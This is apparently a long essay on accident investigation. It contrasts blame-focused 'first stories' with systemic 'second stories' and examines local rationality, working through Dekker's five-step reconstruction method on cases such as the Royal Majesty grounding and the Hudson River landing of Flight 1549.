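Gallbladder surgery is a good example of conflicting goals. Surgeons often remove the gallbladder through small incisions, guided by a video camera. Occasionally a surgeon mistakes the bile duct for another structure and cuts it, which can leave the patient needing a liver transplant. In hindsight, the surgeon should have switched to open surgery, which gives a direct view of the anatomy. But open surgery means more pain and a longer hospital stay, so a surgeon who switches whenever in doubt will harm some patients to protect others. The reactions of colleagues and administrators to a switch also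 affect later decisions. In a study that Cook and Woods describe, Cynthia Dominguez and colleagues showed 20 surgeons and trainees a video of a difficult operation and asked them, as it went on, how comfortable they were with continuing. The surgeons' doubts built up with the difficulties, and there was no single moment at which they had to decide.

Adaptations are the habits people develop to cope with the weaknesses of their tools and conditions. One practitioner began the day by running all the infusion devices at a high rate into a garbage pail for several minutes, to check that no alarm went off. The lawn mower workers also had an adaptation. Reaching up the line helped them keep pace with an uneven flow of mowers, until Paul fell. This illustrates Woods and Cook's principle that success and failure flow from the same sources. An investigator who learns only that the workers had been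 told not to reach will miss how reaching helped them, and may recommend a ban that workers will break the next time the flow is uneven.

Cook and Woods hold that the factors in an accident are "each necessary but only jointly sufficient", meaning that all of them had to be present and no one of them was enough. This fits the start of the infusion incident well, since the wrong assembly and the opened valve would each have been harmless without the other. The description is too strict for the rest of the incident. Without the foil, the drug would still have run into the patient, though someone might have noticed the emptying bag sooner. An investigator should distinguish the factors that cause an accident from those that make it last longer or do more damage.

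The remaining vulnerability is easiest to overlook when nobody has been hurt. Before a transfusion, laboratory technicians identify the antibodies in a patient's blood by reading a pattern of reactions from a table. The rows on the paper form looked so alike that a technician could slip from one to the next by mistake. On some of the hardest problems, practising technicians gave wrong answers nearly half the time. Few patients were harmed, partly because a later check of the chosen blood against the patient's own catches many mistakes. Cook and Woods expect this success to make hospitals reluctant to pay for improvements. In the infusion case, people regarded the first incident as a one-off, and the next came a week later.

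### Three hard cases

Suppose an investigator blames the infusion incidents on the head of the department, who had kept the devices in use although many staff thought they had quirks. (This manager is invented.) The account has moved from the sharp end to the blunt end, but it still rests on one person's omission. Dekker makes the same point about findings of "managerial deficiencies", which leave human error as the conclusion. To turn this into a second story, the investigator would have to ask the same questions about the manager as about the anaesthetists. The devices gave more precise control than the older mechanical ones, and the staff had been coping with the quirks. Perhaps nobody had told the manager about them. The inquiry might still conclude that the decision was poor, but it would also show what another manager in that position would need in order to decide better.

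An investigator might instead conclude that the department had a poor safety culture. If the incidents are the only evidence of that culture, the explanation is circular and would fit any accident in any hospital, even though it sounds like a second story because it blames nobody in particular. It also leads investigators to recommend improving the culture, which gives nobody a specific task. Human Reliability's *The Second Story Has Layers* (2026), an article from a human-factors consultancy, describes a similar problem with psychological explanations. Describing an error as a slip of attention feels analytical, but the account remains a first story until someone asks what shaped the person's attention.

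"Culture" becomes a useful explanation when the investigator replaces it with specific things people did that others can check. In the infusion case, practitioners were used to computerised devices behaving unpredictably, so they saw little reason to investigate a strange episode. Official incident reports contained entries like "user reports problem; cannot duplicate problem" and no narrative that anyone could compare with a new case. After the second incident, practitioners came to see the device itself as a source of trouble and began to report more. Their earlier tolerance of odd behaviour and the sparse reports explain why the problem had stayed hidden, and the hospital can work to change both.

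The hardest case for the theory is an accident where the simple account is right. Imagine that 30 drivers have shared the same vans and the same yard for ten years. One of them has reversed into things eight times, and the other 29 have done so twice between them. The mirrors work, the yard is well lit, and he drives the same routes at the same hours as everyone else. He hits things because he doesn't look behind him, and the remedy is to retrain him or stop him driving. An investigator might also learn something useful by asking who hired him and why nobody acted after the third collision, but the explanation would be the same.

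In *What about People's Own Responsibility?*, also from his handbook, Dekker calls the first story "always incomplete and probably wrong in many ways". Any account is incomplete, but "probably wrong" has to be shown case by case. Cook and Woods are more careful, reporting that the workshop's researchers found the simple stories of celebrated accidents uninformative rather than wrong. The van driver's case differs from the anaesthetists' in the record of other people in the same position. Several practitioners, including a senior one, had trouble with the infusion device, so replacing any of them would not have solved the problem.

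The wrong-leg case is harder to interpret. Many body parts come in pairs, so every surgeon runs some risk of operating on the wrong side, and hospitals have several defences against it. Cook and Woods say that in the Florida case all of those defences broke down or had no effect. Regulators revoked the surgeon's licence to "send a message", and Cook and Woods ask whether the regulators were right about what causes failures and how practitioners react to such messages. In a later note, they mention reports that the same surgeon had since been involved in a "wrong patient" case, where they also see hints of a deeper second story. A sceptic would take the two cases as evidence that the surgeon was unusually prone to error, and they do make that more likely. To settle the question, someone would need to know how often other surgeons in the same hospitals made similar mistakes, and Cook and Woods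 don't give those figures.

### Where to stop

A second story has no natural end. The infusion device's design misled its users. That design presumably reflected how the manufacturer tested it, and the tests reflected what regulators required, which depended on what legislators were willing to fund. Each may have been a real influence. Rasmussen concluded in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that identifying the causes of an accident afterwards depends on a pragmatic "stop-rule", meaning that investigators stop for practical reasons even though more causes remain.

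Investigators may stop because the evidence runs out, because they have reached something so familiar that nobody asks for more, or because they have found something they know how to fix. Inquiries tend to stop early at human error, since mistakes are familiar and retraining is always available. Dekker concludes that there is no root or primary cause of an accident, because accidents have many contributors. That is a reasonable claim about how accidents happen, but an organisation with a limited budget still has to decide what to change first, and some contributors are much better targets than others.

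Where an inquiry should stop depends on its purpose. A lawyer seeking compensation can stop after finding who is liable. An investigator who wants to prevent the next accident should continue until she finds something that someone can change and that would make a difference in other cases too. The off button meets this test because a control that stops the flow would help regardless of what started it, and the researchers included one in their redesign of the device. Legislators' spending priorities don't meet the test unless the investigator reports to the legislature.

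Any stopping rule leaves things out, and second stories are selective too. An article from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) uses the phrase "What You Look For Is What You Find". It argues that investigators work from models of how accidents happen, which they rarely state, and that deadlines, political pressure and the search for liability limit how deep they go. In discussing incident reports, Cook and Woods similarly concede that nobody can observe the pattern of factors behind an incident, so every statement about it is an inference. The infusion researchers specialized in how people work with computers, so they looked at the incident as a breakdown between people and a computer and reached that finding. Experts in staffing or training might have written a different second story about the same operation.

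A selective account can still be well tested. The infusion researchers reproduced the "impossible" state on another device, and their tests showed that the device could behave unpredictably while staff were moving a patient. When a patient with one of these devices later became unstable on the way to intensive care, the researchers warned the doctors about this behavior, but they could not establish afterwards whether the device had contributed. A claim that budget pressure had led the hospital to buy the device would be even harder to confirm, because no laboratory experiment could test it.

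## Local rationality and its limits

The researchers who studied the infusion device treated the anaesthetists as sensible people whom a machine had misled. Interviews and tests supported this view, but the researchers also started from what Woods, Cook and Dekker call local rationality, the principle that people act reasonably given their knowledge, attention, goals and resources at the moment. Without an assumption like this, an investigator would have little reason to expect a second story behind an error.

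Woods and Cook count an action as rational if it made sense to the person who took it, even if it was a mistake or broke the organisation's procedures. They rely on the computer scientist Allen Newell's principle that people use what they know to pursue their goals.

The idea that this rationality has limits comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist. In a 1957 passage that Woods and colleagues quote, he wrote that the mind's capacity is very small compared with the problems it would have to solve to be objectively rational. Nobody can gather all the evidence, recall everything relevant and compare every option, so people use simpler methods that are good enough. Simon called this bounded rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the term now covers theories of both how people decide and how they ought to.

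Woods and colleagues use the idea in both ways. They describe people as limited and conclude that investigators should not measure anyone against an ideal method that nobody could carry out in the time available. They cite experiments by Payne, Bettman and Johnson, in which simplified methods produced more correct choices when people were short of time.

### Knowledge, attention and goals

Woods and Cook sort the limits on people's rationality into three groups: knowledge, attention and goals. The 1994 book illustrates each with an anaesthesia incident that its authors had themselves investigated.

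The incident about knowledge involved an elderly patient who was at risk of losing an arm to a blood clot. The patient also had diabetes, a previous heart attack and signs of heart failure. Emergency room staff gave insulin and a diuretic, a drug that makes the kidneys remove fluid from the body. In the operating room, the anaesthetist raised the patient's low oxygen level and treated very high blood pressure, but the upper reading then fell from about 200 to 90 in ten minutes. The patient survived. Later tests showed that the patient had a heart attack at some point while in the emergency or operating room, which might have happened whatever anyone did.

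The anaesthetist seems to have believed that the patient's blood vessels held too much fluid, as they usually do in heart failure. They held too little, because the diuretic and very high blood sugar had increased urine output. People's knowledge can be wrong, incomplete or "inert", the term psychologists use for knowledge that people have but don't recall when they need it. After the incident this anaesthetist could explain how blood sugar, urine and fluid were connected, so he probably had the knowledge but did not recall it while he was dealing with several problems at once. Woods and colleagues accept that he may instead have misunderstood how these factors interact, since he did not routinely work in heart surgery. An investigator needs to find out which it was, because more teaching in physiology would not help someone who already knew it but failed to recall it.

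In the infusion incident, once the team had ruled out the device, they concentrated on raising the patient's blood pressure, and the drugs they chose were ideal for counteracting the one being infused. This was a sensible use of limited attention. When Schwid and O'Donnell tested anaesthetists on simulated emergencies, about a third undertreated low blood pressure while they concentrated on finding its cause.

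Attention can also go wrong through fixation, when people keep to one reading of a situation despite chances to revise it. De Keyser and Woods described several patterns. Some people repeat the same action or recheck the same instrument although nothing improves. Others explain away every sign of trouble. Still others try one explanation after another but never the right one. The first reading is usually reasonable given the early evidence, and it often takes someone with a fresh view to correct it. But a person who reconsiders at every new signal can't form a coherent picture, and many signals are false alarms. Woods and colleagues warn that investigators can easily fall into hindsight bias when they decide which cue should have changed someone's mind.

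The third incident, about goals, took place on a weekend at a large hospital. The anaesthesiologist in charge had three trainees and five emergency operations waiting, one of them in another building. Someone normally had to stay free in case a badly injured patient arrived. She assigned everyone, including herself, to the waiting cases, which left nobody free for about an hour. The surgeons were pressing her to start, the cases were becoming more urgent, and there was no warning of an injured patient on the way. She also wanted to finish before the late evening, when such patients were more likely to arrive. No such patient came, and many of the staff regarded the day as typical.

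Patients who needed immediate surgery for injuries arrived once or twice a week. If arrivals were spread evenly, the chance of one in a given hour would be between 1 in 168 and 1 in 84, and it was probably lower at that time of day. She had to weigh this against the harm of making urgent patients wait. Investigators could easily have blamed her for breaking the rule if an injured patient had arrived and died, but they could also have blamed her for holding someone back if a waiting patient had deteriorated.

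Organisations can create such conflicts. Woods and Cook describe a plane that crashed at Dryden, Ontario. The captain had wanted to leave some passengers behind so he could carry enough fuel to fly direct. The airline overruled him, so he had to refuel at Dryden, where freezing rain began. Safety rules barred ground staff from de-icing the wings while the engines were running, and he couldn't stop the engines because neither the plane nor the airport had working equipment to restart them. If he stayed, he would strand a full plane and might face sanctions from the company. He tried to take off with ice on the wings. People at first blamed pilot error, but the official investigation took four volumes to explain how the airline, its parent company and the regulator had helped put him in that position.

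### The argument in steps

The reasoning behind local rationality has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People at work rarely intend harm.
2. They act on what they perceive, know and want.
3. Therefore, when an action looks senseless, the investigator is missing part of the person's situation.

The first premise is true of almost every workplace, but it does not rule out deliberate rule-breaking, since people often break rules without meaning any harm. After Three Mile Island, the managers of one nuclear plant required staff to follow written procedures exactly. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory, so the staff quietly departed from them, "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said", as one worker put it. An investigator who is sure that nobody meant harm still has to ask whether anyone knowingly took a risk, and why.

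The second premise holds for actions that people decide on but fails for slips, in which people do something they didn't intend. Nobody can say why raising the landing gear made sense to the B-17 pilots, because they never decided to raise it. Woods and Cook recognise this limit. They use local rationality to explain how people form intentions that turn out to be mistaken, and they mention slips and omissions as a separate area of study.

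Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because people can have the right information and the right goals and still reason badly. The anaesthetist in the heart attack case had evidence of the high blood sugar, the diuretic and the urine output, and he could explain afterwards how they were related. One of his senior colleagues said the treatment "adds up to no logic whatsoever", though that colleague was judging in hindsight and may have been too harsh.

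Ute Fischer and colleagues avoided much of that problem by giving different flight crews the same simulated scenario, with several problems at once. The more effective crews noticed how the problems affected each other and prepared for what was coming. The less effective ones traded one problem for another and were more likely to run out of time. The scenario was the same for every crew, so it cannot explain why some did worse. An investigator could attribute the difference to knowledge or skill, which the principle allows for, but that would still be explaining it by something about the crew.

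The conclusion is still often right. In 2009 a US Airways captain landed his plane on the Hudson River after bird strikes knocked out both engines. Geraghty's *Local Rationality* recounts that simulated flights managed to return to LaGuardia, which made the river landing look unnecessary. But those simulations left out the time the captain needed to think. When a realistic 35-second delay was added, the simulated plane crashed.

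### Whether anything could refute it

The most serious objection to local rationality is that no evidence could count against it. A sufficiently ingenious investigator can find a perspective from which any act made sense. If a driver ran a red light, the investigator can say he was in a hurry and, if that proves false, that he was distracted or thought the road was clear. Because the principle fits every possible action, it doesn't explain why the driver ran the light.

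Geraghty traces local rationality to the philosopher Karl Popper as well as to Simon. Popper held that social scientists should explain actions by assuming that people act appropriately to their situation. He thought this assumption was false as a general claim about people, but recommended it because he considered it necessary for explaining particular actions.

Local rationality can be either a methodological rule that investigators should keep looking for the circumstances that would make an action understandable, or an empirical claim that people were in fact being reasonable.

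In *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations*, Dekker tells investigators that they are "not there yet" if their explanation still depends on negligence or complacency. His example is a private jet that pitched violently up and down during its descent, killing seven passengers who were not wearing seat belts. The pilots faced charges, partly because they had "ignored" a warning light. But the light had been on for four months, and no checklist covered what to do about it.

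A rule like this can't be true or false, but investigators can misuse it. An investigator who can never accept carelessness as the explanation may invent a reason for the act. To prevent this, investigators should support each reason with evidence other than the act itself, so that particular explanations can be refuted. For example, if maintenance records had shown that the light first came on that morning, the explanation that the pilots were used to it would have failed. An investigator who searches thoroughly and finds no reason should be free to report that. Dekker allows for such cases by calling his rule a safe bet.

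The empirical claim can be tested if it is specific enough. Woods and colleagues compare two versions of a nuclear plant accident in which a tube breaks and radioactive water leaks into a part of the plant that should have none. In the textbook version, radiation monitors make the cause obvious. In the other, the monitors have stopped working, and the remaining evidence is weaker and arrives later. Experienced crews took much longer to find the cause in the second version, as did a computer model of a problem solver with limited knowledge and attention. If the crews had been equally slow in both versions, it would have been harder to attribute their errors to the evidence they had.

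Despite the objection, the rule of method still holds as long as investigators may sometimes report that they found no reason. The empirical claim holds only as a generalisation about decisions by people who are trying to do their jobs. *Principle 2. Local Rationality*, from guidance published in 2014 by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, is suitably cautious in saying that "in most cases" people would not have done something that made no sense to them. Geraghty goes too far in rejecting the idea that there was a correct decision to be found. Giving the heart patient more fluid would probably have been better, even if the anaesthetist had an understandable reason for not doing so.

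### Lapses, impairment and murder

A technician who closes 40 valves every morning may one day miss one, even if she is rested, nobody interrupts her, and the valves have clear labels. Asking why it made sense to leave the valve open is pointless, because she never chose to. Woods and Cook say that researchers can often predict what kind of error people will make, but are very weak at predicting when. An investigator may be able to explain why people miss valves, but not why this technician missed one that day. The investigator can still recommend valves that show at a glance whether they are open, which is useful whether or not she had a reason for leaving one open.

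Local rationality only partly explains the actions of an impaired operator. Suppose a train driver drinks late into the night, reports for work at five and passes a red signal. Local rationality may help explain why he went to work, since he may have felt sober or feared losing a day's pay. But it is misleading as an account of how he passed the signal, because alcohol had slowed his reactions and weakened his attention. Saying that he acted reasonably on what he perceived would leave out why he perceived so little. To find that out, investigators need a blood test as well as an interview. A driver who has been awake for 20 hours may have the same trouble with the signal, but investigators would then also need to look at who wrote his roster.

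On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. He acted rationally in Newell's sense, because he used his knowledge of the door and the autopilot to achieve his goal, but calling him rational in this sense adds nothing to saying that he did it on purpose. An investigator who attributed the descent to confusing displays or ambiguous cues would have missed the most important fact, which is that he intended to crash.

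The co-pilot's circumstances still help explain why he was flying. He had hidden a mental illness from the airline, doctors who knew about it had not told the authorities, and he stood to lose his licence and his income. The French investigators made recommendations about these conditions that could prevent another such crash, though the conditions do not make his act any more reasonable.

Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, was harder to recognise as a murderer because his killings resembled ordinary medical care. A court convicted him in 2000 of murdering 15 patients, and a public inquiry later concluded that he had killed about 215. He usually killed with an injection of diamorphine, a strong painkiller. Taken alone, many of the deaths had an innocent explanation, since doctors do give diamorphine to patients in severe pain, and elderly patients do die. In 1998 another doctor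 raised concerns and the police investigated, but the medical records seemed to explain the deaths because Shipman had falsified records. The police dropped the investigation, and he killed three more people.

Another article called *Local Rationality* advises investigators to start by accepting that a decision made sense to the person who made it, even if they deliberately cut corners. This is good advice for most accidents, but in Shipman's case it would have led investigators to look for medical reasons that he was ready to supply. Geraghty uses the case to argue that investigators must examine intent rather than assume it, and adds that understanding why an act made sense does not remove accountability for it.

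Deliberate harm is rare, so investigators have reason to begin by assuming good faith, but a few strong findings can overturn that assumption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 doctor in 100,000 murders patients. An investigator finds that a doctor altered a record after a death, which a murderer is 100 times as likely to have done as another doctor. The odds of murder rise from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000, still very low. Two more findings of the same strength, each independent of the others, would make the odds about 10 to 1 in favour of murder.

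Investigators will not find such evidence unless they look beyond the single event. In the Shipman case, they could compare his patients' deaths with those of other doctors' patients, and check when he had really made the entries in his computer records. The Germanwings investigators looked at the co-pilot's previous flight, earlier that morning, and found that he had several times briefly set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet while the captain was out of the cockpit.

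## Reconstructing the situation from records

To explain why an action made sense, an investigator has to work out what the person knew, wanted and could see. Interviews help, but some people die in the accident and others misremember it, so investigators also depend on records such as flight data, logs and charts. *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (Dekker, 2002) proposes a five-step method for working from these records.

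### The five steps

1. Lay out what happened in the language of the work. The investigator looks for shifts in what people did, actions they took to influence the process, and changes in the process itself, such as an alarm or an automatic shutdown. This produces a timeline, sometimes with a map.
2. Divide the timeline into episodes, usually at points where people's actions or the state of the equipment changed. This produces shorter stretches to analyse one at a time, and a stated reason for where the first one begins.
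3. Establish how the world looked in each episode and how it changed. This adds a second track to the timeline, showing what the instruments displayed at each moment.
4. Identify people's goals, the focus of their attention and the knowledge they were using. This produces an argument about which information they took in and how they interpreted it.
5. Describe the same events in general terms from psychology or human factors, linking each term to the evidence for it. This produces a finding that investigators can compare with other accidents.

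The order matters because investigators often jump from the first step to the last. Dekker gives the example of an investigator who learns that someone underestimated how fast a gap was closing and reports "a loss of situation awareness". Nobody else can check that conclusion because the steps between the evidence and the label are missing. Dekker would keep even "diagnosis" and "decision making" out of the first step, since each covers a lot of behaviour.

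A general label chosen too early also affects which evidence the investigator collects. In December 1995 an American Airlines plane hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, and the official report found that the crew had been hurrying. It cited the captain's request to "keep the speed up in the descent" and the first officer's remark, ten minutes later, that they would "have to scramble to get down" to a different runway. Dekker objects that the investigators took such fragments from over half an hour of flying and grouped them under a theme they had chosen themselves. The crew probably were hurrying, since the flight was almost two hours late and "scramble" is hard to read any other way. But an investigator who first works out what was happening around each remark can ask whether haste explains a particular action, instead of using it to explain all of them.

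The third and fourth steps are separate because information can be available without anyone observing it. After the Cali crash, Boeing listed the indications that would have shown the crew that their plane was turning left, including a bank of about 16 degrees and moving heading indicators. These indications were available, meaning they were physically present in the cockpit. Whether they were observable depended on what the pilots were busy with, looking for and expecting. Investigators cannot tell from a flight recorder which ones the pilots actually observed.

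### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers thought the ship was about 17 miles away, in the shipping lanes. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, did not have Dekker's procedure to follow, but its report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), contains enough detail to try it out.

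A shortened timeline for the first step might read as follows:

- 9 June, 12:52: The ship's GPS receiver, which finds its position from satellites, loses the signal. It recovers briefly and loses it for good at about 13:11.
- 10 June, 16:45: The master telephones the bridge to ask when the chief officer expects to see the BA buoy, which marks the entrance to the lanes.
- 18:45: The chief officer detects a radar target 7 miles away. It passes 1.5 miles to port at about 19:20, but glare from the setting sun stops him from seeing it.
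- 19:30: The master telephones again, and the chief officer tells him that the ship has passed the buoy.
- 20:00: The second officer takes over the watch and soon reduces the radar range from 12 miles to 6.
- 20:30: A lookout reports a yellow light. Shortly afterwards both lookouts report high red lights. The second officer acknowledges the reports but does nothing further.
- 21:45: The master asks whether the second officer has seen the next buoy, BB. He says that he has, although he hasn't.
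- Shortly after 22:10: A lookout reports blue and white water ahead.
- 22:20: The ship veers unexpectedly, and the second officer switches to manual steering. The ship runs aground at 22:25.

A ship's officer would recognise every term in these entries. Another investigator could check that "the second officer reduced the radar range", whereas "he lost awareness of the ship's position" is already a theory. The times of the GPS failure come from a machine that logged course and speed, but most of the other entries come from sworn testimony.

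For the second step, the GPS failure and the changes of watch divide the voyage into four episodes: the departure, the open sea, the approach to the lanes under the chief officer, and the second officer's watch. The choice of starting point affects the explanation. An account that begins at 20:00 on the second day is mostly about an officer who did nothing when lookouts reported strange lights. Dekker suggests starting with the first human action or equipment event close to the accident that set things in motion. Here that is the loss of the GPS signal at 12:52 on the first day. The investigator should also look into what led to this loss. The antenna cable had come apart at its connection, and it ran unsecured across the roof of the bridge, where people sometimes walked.

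### What the bridge displayed

Without satellites, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its heading and speed. It chirped for one second and displayed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters to show that it had no satellite position and was estimating. The receiver was in the chart room behind the bridge's central console, and nobody had connected its external alarm. Wind and current then pushed the ship west-southwest at about half a mile an hour for about 33 hours, which turned its path only about two degrees from the planned one. An officer looking out of the window in the open sea would have had no way to notice the drift.

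From the console, the voyage looked normal, and the officers seemed to have several confirmations of their position, though all of them came from one source. A map on the radar screen showed the ship within 200 metres of its planned track. The autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate and would have sounded a loud alarm if the GPS position had differed by more than 200 metres. But the GPS receiver was now estimating from the same heading and speed, so the two positions agreed. The officers also plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart agreed as well.

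Two manufacturers had contributed to this. Raytheon's GPS receiver marked its data as invalid when it was estimating its position. STN Atlas had not programmed its autopilot to read that marking because its designers expected a failed GPS receiver to send blank fields or an unchanging position.

The ship did have an independent source of position data, a Loran-C receiver that used signals from radio stations on land. After the grounding, it showed the ship's correct position. The autopilot could not compare the two systems, so an officer had to walk to the chart room to compare them.

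The main cues can be set side by side:

| What was shown | How it looked to the officers | What it meant in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| "SOL" and "DR" on the GPS receiver | They testified that they did not see the letters | The receiver was estimating the position |
| No position alarm | The GPS was working | The autopilot was comparing two estimates made from the same data |
| A radar target where the BA buoy should be | The BA buoy | Probably the AR buoy, which marks a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes |
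| No sign of the BB buoy | Perhaps the radar had missed it | The ship was not in the lanes |
| High red lights to port | Not known | Radio towers on Nantucket |
| Blue and white water ahead | Not known | Probably shallow water |

The middle column is the hardest to fill in. For the last two rows, the NTSB had the lookouts' testimony that the second officer acknowledged their reports, but no evidence of how he interpreted them.

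### What the officers were doing and what they knew

For the fourth step, the normal work of a watch gives a good idea of the officers' goals. They had to keep the ship on its track, plot its position every hour and tell the master when they passed each buoy. The map on the radar screen in front of them seemed to meet the first goal.

Their experience with GPS trouble probably matters most. The officers had seen the receiver lose its signal before, in episodes they called "chopping". The letters appeared, the position alarm usually sounded, and the map jumped about for a few minutes. The failures they remembered had been obvious, so they had some reason to expect the next one would be too. The NTSB thought they probably did not know that the alarm might not sound when the receiver was estimating the ship's position. The system had also been reliable for three and a half years.

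This makes the chief officer's mistake fairly easy to understand. He expected a buoy at a certain time, bearing and distance, and a target appeared on his radar as expected. By coincidence, it was a different buoy. The NTSB still criticised him for not identifying it by eye, and the criticism has some force even without hindsight, because checking by eye is meant to catch such coincidences. He also did not tell the master or the second officer that he had seen the buoy only on radar.

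The second officer's conduct is harder to explain. He had joined the ship on 1 May and had been standing watches alone for about three weeks. He testified that he reported seeing the BB buoy because he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and because the radar might not have picked the buoy up. This explains why he believed the ship was in the right place, but not why he gave the master a false report when, under the ship's written procedures, officers were to notify the master if a navigation mark failed to appear on time. On earlier trips he had found the buoys both by eye and by radar, so failing to find this one should have seemed unusual to him. He may have been reluctant to look unsure in front of the master, but nothing in the NTSB's report supports that guess, and an investigator should label it as one.

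### A general description

For the fifth step, the most useful concept in the NTSB's report is "primary/backup inversion", from a 1980 paper by Wiener and Curry. People who have a main indicator and a backup warning may come to rely on the warning and stop checking the indicator. On the Royal Majesty, the letters on the receiver were the main indicator and the position alarm was the backup. Each part of the concept matches something on the timeline. Earlier failures had set off the alarm, the officers read coordinates from the receiver without attending to the letters, and on this voyage the alarm never sounded.

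The NTSB found the same pattern in a 1987 airline crash near Detroit, where the crew had apparently trusted a warning system instead of checking the flaps and slats. A shipping company could learn little from a report that described only the flaps, but it can use the finding about the warning system to look for other places where its officers wait for an alarm.

The NTSB's statement of probable cause lists "overreliance" on automation first, but this is a weaker finding. It implies that the officers trusted the equipment too much, without establishing how much trust the equipment's record justified. In the same statement, the NTSB also blames the company's training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on several cues. Elsewhere it lists what he should have done at each point, which is one of the habits that lead to first stories. Its chapters on the alarms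 and the bridge layout are much closer to a second story, and they led to recommendations for the manufacturers as well as the cruise line.

### Testing a counterfactual on Flight 1549

Dekker accepts that counterfactuals can help investigators find countermeasures, but they mislead if they are tested using knowledge that the people involved did not have. The NTSB's simulator study of US Airways Flight 1549, which landed on the Hudson River, shows how much difference that knowledge can make.

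Canada geese had struck both engines about 4.5 miles from the nearest suitable runway at LaGuardia, and the question was whether the captain could have glided to an airport instead. In April 2009 a group led by the NTSB, with members from Airbus, the airline, the pilots' association and the French investigation agency, tried it in simulators in Toulouse. They reproduced the wind, weight, speed and altitude of the flight. The pilots knew in advance what would happen and turned towards an airport as soon as the engines lost thrust. After discarding five runs for bad data or malfunctions, the group had 15 left:

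| Attempted landing | Runs | Successful |
|---|---:|---:|
| LaGuardia runway 22, immediate turn | 6 | 2 |
| LaGuardia runway 13, immediate turn | 7 | 5 |
| Teterboro runway 19, immediate turn | 2 | 1 |
| All immediate turns | 15 | 8 |
| LaGuardia runway 13, after 35 seconds | 1 | 0 |

The 53 per cent success rate for immediate turns is evidence about whether the plane had enough height and speed to reach a runway. The pilots in the simulator did not need to work out what had hit them, how much thrust they had lost or where to go. The real captain took control about 12 seconds after the strike and called for a checklist five seconds later. About a minute after the strike, he told air traffic control that they might end up in the Hudson.

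A fair counterfactual changes only the action under discussion and keeps the information and time people actually had. An immediate turn fails this test because it also assumes that the crew understood the emergency sooner than they did. The group's 35-second delay was meant to account for that time. The NTSB concluded that landing on the river gave the people on board the best chance of survival.

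That conclusion rests partly on a single delayed run, which is very little evidence. Even if half of all delayed returns succeeded, a single attempt would fail half the time. The airline's checklist provides some support. It gave an average descent of 1,600 feet a minute in a steady glide, and a range of about 2.5 miles for every 1,000 feet of height. At those rates, the plane would have lost about 930 feet and 2.3 miles of range in 35 seconds, while still heading away from the airport. More delayed runs, with delays of different lengths, would have made the case stronger.

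The captain also had to consider what would happen if he tried to return to LaGuardia and fell short. He called the return an "irrevocable choice", since he would have nowhere else to land and a direct route would have crossed Manhattan. Even with an immediate turn, 7 of the 15 simulated attempts failed. A captain who knew those odds could reasonably have preferred the river.

CBS News ran the headline "NTSB: Sully Could Have Made it Back to LaGuardia", although the story added that the river had been the better choice. *A final look at Flight 1549* (MPR News, 2010) reports that Airbus also called a return to runway 13 "technically feasible" but thought the pilots had decided correctly. Both statements about the plane are true without being criticisms of the captain.

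The same rule separates good and bad counterfactuals about the Royal Majesty. Its depth alarm was normally set to sound at 3 metres of water under the keel, but on this voyage it was set to 0, the setting for harbours. The NTSB estimated that the usual setting might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. This counterfactual is fair because nobody needed to know about the shoal to set the alarm correctly at the start of the voyage. The claim that he should have realised what the red lights meant needs more support. Researchers could test it by putting other officers in a simulator with a map that shows them on track, and counting how many question the map when a lookout reports the lights.

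### Where analysts can disagree

A record, whether from a ship, a cockpit or an AI agent's transcript, can show what information was present but not whether anyone noticed it or how they interpreted it. On the Royal Majesty, the officers read their position every hour from a display that also showed "SOL" and "DR", and they all testified that they had not seen the letters. If this is true, larger letters on the central console might have helped. But the log is also consistent with the possibility, which the NTSB raises, that the officers had seen the letters so often during chopping that they no longer paid attention to them. In that case, a separate warning for long failures would help more than larger letters.

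The fourth and fifth steps therefore depend on inference. Dekker acknowledges this, calling any such account "a fictional story" that investigators should revise as new evidence comes in. Two careful analysts could agree on the whole timeline and still disagree about the second officer. One might describe a newcomer misled by a convincing display, and the other an officer who concealed a missing buoy. Evidence supports both descriptions, and they would lead to different recommendations.

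Dekker doesn't report an experiment on how often analysts disagree in practice. He illustrates the steps with examples, and says the systematic study of human contributions to accidents lacks common methods. A useful test would be to give several teams the same records and compare their results after every step. If the teams agreed on the timeline but not on the goals and attention of the people involved, that would suggest the steps organize the evidence without settling how to interpret it. Even perfect agreement would not prove the teams right, since they might share the same assumptions.

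Others can still check a single reconstruction and find it wrong. Woods, whom Dekker quotes, says that investigators should have more confidence in an account when it covers all the known data, including the anomalies. One troublesome anomaly in the Royal Majesty case is the chief officer's testimony that he compared the GPS with Loran-C at 17:00 and 18:00, and that Loran-C put the ship only about 1 mile southeast of the GPS position. If the ship drifted at a steady rate, it was about 14 miles to the west by 17:00. If the buoy he passed at 19:20 was the AR buoy, the ship was then about 15.5 miles west of its track, almost exactly where a steady drift would have put it.

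The testimony was probably inaccurate, because Loran-C would have had to be badly wrong that afternoon and right by the evening, and the NTSB found no evidence of a fault. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems, but it did not explain the chief officer's figures. He may have misread the receiver, remembered a comparison from another day, or never made one. If he made the comparison but misread the receiver, an account that says the officers stopped checking is wrong about him, and the remedy might be a clearer way to compare the two positions.

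An investigator can also look for evidence that wasn't used to build the account. If old charts showed that the same officers had regularly plotted Loran-C positions on earlier voyages, they would seem much less likely to have come to depend on the alarm. If most crews in a simulator noticed the letters within an hour or two, the investigator would have to look for something particular to this crew.

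## Interviewing the people who were there

An investigator would have to ask the Royal Majesty's second officer how he interpreted the red lights that the lookouts reported, because no log could show this. His answer might depend on how and when she asked.

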